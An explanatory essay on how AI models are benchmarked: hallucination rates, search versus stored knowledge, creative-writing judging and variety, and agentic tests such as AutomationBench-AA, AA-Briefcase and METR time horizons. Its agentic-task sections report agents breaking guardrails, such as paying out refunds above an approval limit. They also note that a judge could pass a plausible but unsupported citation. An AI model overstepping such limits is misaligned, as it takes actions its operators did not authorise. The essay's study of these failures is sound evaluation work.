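The second formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the current version, gives the same definition. People often misread the rate as the share of all answers that are wrong. For example, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it that way while reporting 54 percent accuracy and an 88 percent hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These figures add up to 142 percent, so they can't be shares of the same total. Under the actual definition, the model gave wrong answers to 88 percent of the 46 percent of questions it didn't get right, or about 40 percent of all questions.

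The Artificial Analysis composite index gives 10 of its 100 points to accuracy on the current test and 5 to the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Wrong | 900 | 300 |
| Declined | 600 | 1,500 |
| Accuracy | 1,500 / 3,000 = 50% | 1,200 / 3,000 = 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 900 / 1,500 = 60% | 300 / 1,800 = about 17% |
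| Points for accuracy | 10 × 0.50 = 5.0 | 10 × 0.40 = 4.0 |
| Points for not hallucinating | 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 | 5 × 0.83 = about 4.2 |
| Total | 7.0 | about 8.2 |

Model B scores higher although it answers fewer questions correctly. This ranking makes sense for a user who can't check the answers, because 80 percent of B's answers are right, compared with 62.5 percent of A's. A user who checks everything might prefer A. The ranking also depends on the weights, and A would score higher if accuracy counted more than about 4.3 times as much as not hallucinating.

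The hallucination rate partly measures a model's propensity to answer without knowing. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and receive all 5 points. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. A guess raises the expected net score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, but a model that declined every question would still score 0. Jackson and colleagues concede that a score of 0 would have ranked fourth out of 36 in their original test.

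No tested model declined nearly every question, but a very small model's low hallucination rate may still reflect how often it declines to answer. On the Artificial Analysis page, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8 percent. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion weights, and it may decline most of the questions.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12 percent. That is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right, so even the most accurate model has a hallucination rate of roughly 57 percent. Accuracy has risen fast since November 2025, when the best models reached 39 percent on the original 6,000 questions. The new version is harder for most models because Artificial Analysis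 removed questions that had become too easy.

### Why models know different things

Larger models tend to have more knowledge. Among models with public weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of weights, but hallucination rates didn't consistently fall. Size doesn't determine which facts a model has, though. In Jackson and colleagues' original test, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

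Which model appears to have broader knowledge can also depend on the language of the test. The questions discussed so far are all in English, and many come from American and British sources. On a set of short Russian questions, Yandex's 80-billion-weight model scored 86.5 percent, ahead of the 83.2 percent scored by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of English questions, DeepSeek's model led by 89.4 percent to 79.0.

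Yandex also found that a fact has to appear often enough in the training text for a model to learn it. When its engineers added useful pages to a much larger collection, scores on factual questions sometimes fell. They thought this was because each useful fact made up a smaller share of the whole. Having the model rewrite pages in different styles helped more than repeating the same pages.

### The argument from search

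Many products now let a model search the web, so what it has memorised may matter less. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks that stored facts may even do harm. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says that training on internet text has two unrelated effects, giving the model knowledge and making it intelligent. He suspects that models rely too much on the knowledge and so do badly at anything unlike what is on the internet. He would like to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving ability. His post, reproduced in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, describes this core as a model with a few billion weights that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability.

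Karpathy calls the knowledge in a model's weights a "hazy recollection" of its training documents, and compares text in the prompt to working memory. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, notes that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so its weights have room for about 0.07 bits per token. The same model keeps about 320 kilobytes for each token in the text it is currently reading, around 35 million times as much. That is why a model answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in the prompt. The blogger Sean Goedecke concludes that if tiny models reason almost as well as large ones and lack only the facts, they should have tools to look the facts up.

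Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The facts that a task requires are somewhere the model can search.
2. The model can tell which facts it is missing and what to search for.
3. It can pick out the reliable and relevant pages and use them correctly.
4. Searching is cheap enough, and available wherever the work happens.
5. A model can lose most of its stored facts and still reason well.

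If all five hold, stored knowledge no longer matters, and a small model that can search is as capable as a large one that relies on what it learned in training. The experiments so far support this for short, isolated facts, but much less for tasks in which the model has to work out which facts are relevant.

Search can mostly find the facts needed to answer short questions. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex compared a smaller model that had a search tool with a larger model that had none, and the smaller one did substantially better on short factual questions. The engineers then found that more than 60 percent of the pages that had proved useful were missing from their final training text. They had never collected 41 percent of the pages, and filters had discarded another 24 percent. A model cannot use reasoning to recover a fact that was never in its training text, so this finding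 strongly favours search. But Yandex did not include the larger model with search in the comparison, which would have shown whether stored knowledge still helps when both models can look things up.

Cheng and colleagues come closer to that comparison, because they tested 15 models both from memory and with the same search engine. From memory, GPT-5 mini got 16.0 percent right and GPT-4.1 got 51.5 percent. With search, GPT-5 mini scored 67.9 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 64.6. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between memory and search scores is only about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A buyer whose product always searches should therefore look at the search score.

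However, the two tests use different questions, so these figures don't show that knowledge is useless in a search. The researchers removed questions from the search test if Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer them without searching, so memory matters less there by design. Gemini 3 Pro also came first on both tests and made fewer searches than the other top models.

A model has to detect a gap in its knowledge before it can search for what is missing. GPT-5 mini was good at this, declining to answer 67.6 percent of the questions in the memory test. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but few hallucinations may suit work with search tools. This is the strongest argument for a cognitive core. Karpathy likewise imagines a billion-weight model that can detect when it lacks knowledge, in a passage from the Patel interview quoted on the company blog Solenya.

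Training a model to search doesn't guarantee that it learns to tell when it needs to. *AdaSearch* (2025) examines Search-R1, a method that gives a model a search tool and rewards it for right answers. The resulting model, with 7 billion weights, got more answers right than a version trained without search, but it searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory.

A model also needs some knowledge to write a good query. Jackson and colleagues point out that it has to understand the context and acronyms in a request before it can search efficiently. People also find it harder to search when they lack background knowledge. On GPQA, experts with doctorates score 65 percent, while skilled people from outside the field score 34 percent even with web access, not far above the 25 percent they would get by guessing. Web access didn't bring outsiders up to the experts'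 level, though part of the gap comes from reasoning rather than missing facts.

**Noticing that a fact is relevant.** This seems to me the weakest part of the argument.

One legal question that Yandex used in training is whether an insolvency administrator's violation of Russian bankruptcy law can count as insignificant under Article 2.9 of the administrative code if it caused no actual harm. The answer is no, because Article 14.13(3), which the question doesn't mention, requires no proof of harm. A model that looks up only Article 2.9 might well get this wrong. A lawyer needs to suspect that a provision like Article 14.13(3) exists, but doesn't need to remember its wording. Search is the better way to get the wording, since an earlier Yandex model, given only an article number, reproduced the text correctly in just 6 percent of cases.

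A model can find the right page and still answer incorrectly. Cheng and colleagues also gave models a document and asked for a long answer based only on it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this 74.2 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 did so only 36.2 percent of the time, although it scored 74.8 percent on the search test.

There is less evidence on whether models can tell good sources from bad ones. For the search test, human raters kept only questions with a single correct answer that was unlikely to change within five years. This makes grading fair, but it also removes many questions on which sources disagree, such as those a user might ask about a disputed medical treatment.

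In the search test, models averaged between three and five searches per question. That is manageable for one fact but adds up when a task needs dozens. Yandex's engineers report that answers requiring several rounds of search take longer, and that irrelevant text can accumulate along the way, making it harder to produce a complete and coherent answer. They therefore want the model itself to have broad knowledge and use search for rare or recent facts. However, larger models, which can store more facts, are generally more expensive to run on every request, including those that need no facts. Whether storing facts or searching for them is cheaper depends on how often the same knowledge is needed.

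Some work also has to be done offline. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, on machines with no internet connection, so an agent has only the supplied files and what is in its weights. A defender of the cognitive core could reply that an offline machine can store an encyclopedia. That would cover general facts, but the model would still have to know what to look up.

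Karpathy sees a difficulty in separating reasoning from factual knowledge. In a 2024 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He expects that models will have to get larger before they can get smaller, because large models are needed to rewrite the data in a form that teaches thinking more directly.

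Yandex's comparison of models that had not yet been trained as assistants suggests that the ability to solve problems is partly separate from breadth of knowledge. Qwen3.5-35B has about an eighth as many weights as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and scored far lower on tests of knowledge, with 62.4 percent against 83.2 on the short Russian questions and 71.4 against 89.4 on TriviaQA. Yet it did slightly better on competition mathematics problems, with 81.9 percent against 80.7, and much better on programming problems, with 50.4 against 38.1. However, Qwen's model is several times larger than the one Karpathy describes, and it still has considerable encyclopedic knowledge, since it can answer 71 percent of trivia questions from memory.

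## Creative writing and other work without an answer key

A model is capable of creative writing if it can reliably produce text that readers find both good and original, in response to requests that many different texts would satisfy. This follows the usual definitions of human creativity. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) cites two, which define a creative product as original and effective, or as novel, surprising and valuable. Other definitions also cover the author and the writing process, and a language model may fail to meet those no matter what it writes, but tests of capability assess only the text.

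Requests with many acceptable answers are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had a model sort 37,426 short English requests to a chatbot, and it placed 26,070 of them in this category. These included requests for slogans and product descriptions as well as stories.

This kind of work has no answer key, and readers disagree about how good it is. Its value also depends partly on how much it differs from other work, since a good slogan is worth much less if a competitor's chatbot has produced the same one. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers received ideas from an AI model. Readers judged these writers' stories better written and more creative than those of writers working alone, but the stories were also more alike.

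### Votes between pairs of outputs

The voting site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, publishes a separate ranking for creative writing. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among 425 models, with a rating of 1,525, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon second, with 1,521. Such ratings are normally Bradley–Terry scores on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. On that scale, Fable 5.2's four-point lead means it should win only 50.6 percent of its comparisons with Gemini 4 Argon. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model rated 1,266, should beat Fable 5.2 about 18 percent of the time.

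One advantage of voting is that nobody has to define good writing first. But Surge AI argues that voters often spend only a few seconds on a comparison and so reward polish over coherence. Its example is a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. Surge promotes a rival ranking judged by expert writers, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism, but a quick reader could easily miss a mistake like that.

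A single rating also hides differences in taste. Suppose half of all voters always prefer model A's spare prose and the other half always prefer model B's ornate style. The two models get equal ratings, just as they would if voters could hardly tell them apart. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue that one global score can systematically misrepresent users who want different things from a model.

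*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured how much judgments of human and AI writing depend on the reader. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American postgraduate writing programmes and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 samples of the author's work and a detailed outline of the excerpt's content. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. In a second round, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

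| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, likeness to the author | 29% | 51% |
| Specially trained models, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Specially trained models, likeness to the author | 74% | 80% |

The first two rows are converted from the study's odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. For example, the odds ratio for the experts' view of quality is 0.13. This is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, and it corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt 27 percent of the time.

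With ordinary prompting, the two groups of readers disagreed about whether people or models wrote better. The general readers also barely agreed among themselves. Their agreement about quality was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the experts. A site with enough votes can calculate a precise average of such opinions, but the average doesn't predict well what any one reader will like.

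The extra training reversed the experts' preference, at a median cost of $81 per author, including generating the text. GPT-4o's usual style was therefore partly a default rather than the limit of its ability, although training on an author's complete works also teaches a model a good deal about that author's writing. The study is weaker evidence about invention, because the outline supplied the events of each excerpt, and it didn't test whether a model can sustain a novel.

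### Judge models with rubrics

Expert readers are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks have a model score the writing against a rubric, a written list of qualities. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,239 tasks in six areas, from law and finance to literature. A language model writes five criteria for each task. For a 500-word executive summary, one criterion might cover length and another the use of the supplied figures. A second model scores the reply from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the final score is the average. The researchers report 83 percent agreement with human judgements, compared with 65 and 59 percent for two sets of fixed criteria.

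They also used the critic to pick the better half of 24,000 training samples. A small Qwen model trained on that half rose from 7.43 to 8.49, just behind DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest score in the comparison at 8.55. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the critic recognises good writing. But the same critic gave the final scores, so the small model may simply have learned to produce writing that this critic scores highly.

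EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 combines a rubric with paired comparisons. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model answers 32 prompts three times, and a judge model scores the 96 pieces and compares them with other models' work. The LLM Stats page ranks Grok-4.1 Thinking first of 13 models with 1,721.9 and a Qwen model third with 87.5 percent. The first number looks like a rating from comparisons and the second like a rubric score, so the ranking doesn't mean much.

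The main worry about judge models is that they prefer the way models write. Tutone and colleagues collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models, and had human readers and a judge model rate them on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The readers found the two groups about equally creative, giving the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its creativity scores could not be used to rank the five models.

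The judge's scores for the human stories did vary, but they correlated little with the readers' scores. The rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It was highest, at 0.31, for elaboration (roughly, the amount of detail), which was also the quality that the judge's creativity scores followed most closely. Simpler automatic measures did no better. One of them, the Creativity Index, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' creativity scores.

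The same bias appears in more practical writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts and a Qwen judge model compared literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. The judge's assessments matched the experts' moderately well on which drafts covered the expected papers. On overall usefulness, the experts ranked the human drafts first, but the judge rated them at 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts at 2,490, a gap so wide that it would almost never prefer a human draft to one of GPT-5.2's.

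Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that judge models' scores matched people's much less well when the replies were of similar quality or the raters disagreed. Leading models often produce replies of similar quality, so judge models are least dependable when ranking the top models, which buyers look at first.

### Variety across many outputs

Votes and rubrics both evaluate outputs one or two at a time, so a tester who wants to know whether a model repeats itself has to collect many outputs and compare them. The usual method starts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. For a set of outputs,

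variety = 1 − the average cosine similarity over all pairs.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, although both belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family.

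Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. They measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61 percent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the repetition is real but smaller than it first appeared. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* now says that the unrelated requests are only a reference point for the scale.

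Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers mentioned a river. That may not be a fault, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers online to see whether models make the comparison more often than people do, but they left those answers out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

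Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, do have a human baseline. They took stories from a Reddit forum where several people respond to the same prompt, and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, write stories for those prompts. An annotator reads one story and decides which of two others has the more similar narrative. For most of the experiment the annotator was an automatic method, which agreed with people 82 percent of the time. (Two people agreed with each other 86 percent of the time.)

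When the first story and one of the other two came from the same model, the method picked the matching story 80 to 90 percent of the time for most models. For human stories the figure was 30.8 percent. This comparison is a little unfair because the human stories came from many authors, and a single author might also repeat themselves. But stories by different models also resembled one another. Given a story by one model, human annotators judged another model's story to be closer than a human one 91 percent of the time.

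It is less clear whether models can't vary their work or just don't do so by default. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for example by asking for a metaphor that other models would not choose. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories and told it to write something as different as possible, but this had little effect on the narratives. Sameness in short metaphors may therefore be partly a tendency that a better prompt can change, while sameness in plots looks more like a limit on what current models can do.

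Variety alone is not a measure of good writing, since a model that strings words together at random would score very well.

### How the three measures rank the same models

Suppose three models each write ten stories about a lighthouse. Model A writes an excellent story about a keeper who receives letters from his dead wife, then writes it nine more times with different names. Model B writes ten different stories of mixed quality, and model C writes ten different stories that make little sense. For simplicity, suppose also that all readers agree on each story's score and vote for the higher-scoring story, and that the judge model is accurate.

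| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores out of 10 | 9 every time | 10, 10, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 | 4 every time |
| Votes won against the other two | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Average score from the judge | 9.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Average similarity of its stories | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Variety | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Different stories scoring 8 or more | 1 | 7 | 0 |

Votes and the judge rank the models A, B, C, and the variety measure reverses that order. No measure puts B first, though B is the best choice for someone who wants ten ideas, or who will read all ten stories and keep the best. A is better for someone who wants one dependable story and doesn't mind that other users will get it too.

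The last row of the table combines quality and variety, and B wins easily. A tester using such a count has to decide how good a story must be to count and how different two stories must be to count separately. Either decision can change the ranking.

### Whether models became worse writers

Some users complain that newer models write worse than older ones. In *The AI revolution is optimizing for the wrong things*, Ahmadi goes further, claiming that every large language model is getting worse at writing because developers concentrate on coding and agents. His evidence is a decline his team saw on its own tests for clients, but he gives no scores and names no models. He founded Wizard Labs and advises companies to build custom tests, so he has a commercial interest in persuading them that public rankings are not enough. His concern has some basis, since at least one leading index includes no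 writing test and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has admitted that GPT-5.2's writing suffered.

Arena's votes support the narrower claim that some of OpenAI's newer models are worse at creative writing than older ones. In the November 2026 creative writing ranking, GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is 71st and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o is 92nd. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting is 163rd, and GPT-5.2 at the same setting is 145th. All four positions come from the same day, so newer rivals can't explain the order. Heavy reasoning doesn't fully explain it either, because GPT-5 Chat is only 138th. GPT-5.1 at the high setting is 83rd, so the decline was not steady.

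The votes contradict the claim that every model got worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, is 63rd, Opus 4.5 is 33rd and Opus 4.6 is seventh. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 61st and Gemini 3 Pro is 14th. Not every upgrade helped. Opus 4.7 is nine points below Opus 4.6, though with that gap the older model should win only about 51 percent of their comparisons.

These are mostly the opinions of general readers, and in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study such readers preferred prompted AI prose that experts disliked. Editors could therefore think the prose has become worse even as voters rate it higher. To find out, the same expert readers would have to compare prose from successive versions of each model without knowing which version wrote it.

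There is better evidence that models have become more alike. Patel and colleagues gave the same open-ended prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, then measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers from different companies' models. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 requests of the kind people send to chatbots, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the distance fell every time.

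As AI answers become more alike, people who read many of them keep seeing the same ideas and could feel that the writing has got worse, even if each answer is as good as before. But the change on realistic requests was small and took three years, so it is unlikely to explain why users noticed a sudden drop between one version of a model and the next.

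## Completing multistep tasks

A model can write a story in one reply, but much office work and programming takes dozens of actions, each of which depends on the result of the previous one. A model's agentic task performance is how well it does such work, usually measured as the share of multistep tasks in which it achieves the required result with given tools and in a given harness.

Multistep tasks require abilities that exam questions hardly test. For example, a company might give an agent a customer's request to cancel a subscription and refund last month's payment. The agent has to plan, reading the refund policy before it changes anything, because the policy determines what it may do. It has to find the customer's record and send the billing software a command in the right form. If it changes the record of another customer with the same name, it has to detect the error and undo it.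 It has to respect the limit on refunds even when breaking it would be the quickest way to satisfy the customer. Finally, it has to continue until the confirmation email goes out and then stop, without cancelling a second subscription that the customer didn't mention.

Recovering from errors matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose each step has a 99 percent chance of going right and any uncorrected error ruins the task. An agent that corrects no errors completes about 60 percent of 50-step tasks (0.99^50) and 37 percent of 100-step tasks. An agent that corrects nine errors out of ten completes about 90 percent of 100-step tasks, because only one step in a thousand does lasting damage. These figures are only illustrative, since real errors aren't independent of one another, but they show how a model that seldom makes a mistake can still be a poor agent.

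### AutomationBench-AA: a program checks the result

AutomationBench tests requests much like the one above. Zapier, whose software connects other companies' business applications, developed it. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) explain that earlier tests rarely required models to work across several applications, find out how to operate each one and follow a written policy all at once. Artificial Analysis runs a version called AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 private tasks in finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support.

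According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each task begins by setting up a small simulated company with its own customer records, email threads and spreadsheets. The agent receives a request like one an operations employee would get. The company's applications simulate products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The agent uses them through endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts one particular kind of command, instead of through screens and buttons. It has to discover which of about 500 endpoints it needs. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets a limit of 50 turns.

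When the agent stops, a program inspects the company's data and ignores the agent's closing message. It checks objectives, which are conditions the agent had to make true, and guardrails, which are conditions that were true at the start and that the agent had to keep true. The score for a task is the share of objectives met, or zero if the agent broke any guardrail.

Suppose the refund request has four objectives: mark the subscription as cancelled, enter the refund in a spreadsheet, email the customer and tell the account manager. One guardrail forbids refunds above $500 without approval.

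| What the agent did | Objectives met | Guardrails broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps, but refunded $600 without approval | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0% |
| Everything except telling the account manager | 3 of 4 | 0 | 75% |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0% |

The rule is arguably lenient on the first agent, though it looks harsh. That agent paid out $600 without permission, yet it gets the same score of zero as the idle agent, which left the company as it was.

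Even the best models lose a lot of points for breaking guardrails. Google's Gemini 4 Neon led Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page in late November 2026 with 79.3 percent, but it completed 94 percent of objectives when violations are ignored. If it met about as many objectives in the tasks where it broke a guardrail as in the others, it broke one in about one of every six tasks. Every model in the first results, published in July, broke some guardrails (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The page now lists an average of 0.00 violations per task for a few small, older models, such as Gemma 3 27B, probably because they do too little to break a guardrail.

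Scores also vary between departments. On Zapier's own leaderboard, which reports separate runs, the best HR score is 43.3 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs each task only once, so its score doesn't show whether an agent that succeeded would succeed again.

### AA-Briefcase: judges grade the documents

A program can check whether a customer record has changed, but not whether a market analysis is good. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase to test models on work like market analysis. It has 91 tasks in four simulated business projects, which cover data science, product management, banking operations and strategy in heavy industry. Each project runs for several simulated weeks, with two to five tasks a week. Together the projects include thousands of files, including chat logs, interview transcripts, spreadsheets and board papers.

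For each task, the agent gets a description of the project, the week and the job, along with the exact names of the files to hand in. It can run commands on an isolated computer for up to 500 turns. According to the instructions, every command starts afresh, so if the agent changes folder in one command, it will be back in the original folder for the next. Anything that needs the internet will fail, and the agent should recognise this from the error messages and change its plan instead of retrying. It can't ask anyone questions, so it has to write down its assumptions.

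The agent ends the task by calling a "finish" tool and listing its files. Judges see only the listed files, so an agent can do the work and still fail if it doesn't list them. A second tool lets the agent give up, but the instructions reserve it for tasks that are impossible, not just difficult.

The grading combines a rubric of pass-or-fail checks with paired comparisons. One check in Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite*, a public example, concerns a one-page market overview. The agent submits a PDF and the source file that generates it, and fails the check if the two don't match or if the overview runs past one page. It also fails if the page is larger than A3, which prevents an agent from fitting several pages of material onto one oversized sheet. Other checks cover whether the agent found requirements buried in the source files and reached the right conclusions. Judge models then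 compare the submission with another model's, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation.

The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single judge decides each check, and the mix of companies is meant to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family. A more serious weakness is that the rubric judge never sees the source files and is instructed to accept a citation that is present, specific and well formed. A rubric item can state the correct figure, which will catch many mistakes, but a plausible citation to something the file doesn't contain could still pass.

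Artificial Analysis combines the three results into one rating by treating rubric scores as matches between models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first on the *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page with 1,811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,781. The margins of error for the first two overlap. Gemini 4 Neon, the leader on AutomationBench-AA, had 1,697. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Gemini should win about one in three comparisons with Sonnet 5.5. Both benchmarks test office work, but the best model at operating business software within the rules is evidently not the best at writing reports.

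Although the benchmark is labelled "multi-week", a model completes each task in a separate run and doesn't see what it handed in before. In later weeks, every model gets the same reference versions of the earlier documents. This makes the comparison fair because a bad first week can't spoil the rest, as it would in a real project. The benchmark therefore tests the ability to complete long tasks within a project more than the ability to carry a project through.

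### Comparisons with professional work

A rating also doesn't show whether any of the reports were good enough to use, since a model can be rated above other models for work that a client would reject. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use human work as the standard instead.

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. In the original design, people who work in an occupation compare a model's work with an experienced professional's, without knowing which is which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA on 220 of the tasks, in which a panel of judge models compares AI submissions with one another. Its ratings are relative to a DeepSeek model fixed at 1,600, so readers can't tell from them how often a model matches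 a professional.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. That figure is now more than a year old and is probably a poor guide to current agents. Still, GDPval and the Index gave very different impressions of models from the same few months, partly because many of the freelance projects were larger and involved video or 3D design.

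### How the time horizon works

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the tasks were. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed an easy-to-picture unit called the time horizon. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half hours. An agent then attempts every task six times.

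METR next fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same formula as in educational testing, with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two raises the difficulty as much as going from four hours to eight. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

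Suppose an agent gets these results:

| Time a human expert needs | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A curve with β = 0.6 fits the results and crosses 50 percent at two hours, although none of the tasks takes two hours. The crossing point is easy to check by eye because the results at one hour and four hours are equally far from 50 percent, and two hours is halfway between one and four on a logarithmic scale. The same curve crosses 80 percent at about 24 minutes, so someone who needs that success rate would have to give this agent much shorter tasks.

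A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

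### The latest horizons and their margins of error

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy for models. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

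Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The researchers estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

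The new doubling time of about 110 days doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up during 2026. METR's best-known estimate, a doubling every seven months, covers 2019 to 2025. For the period since 2024 alone, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already found doubling times of 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 days with a revised one.

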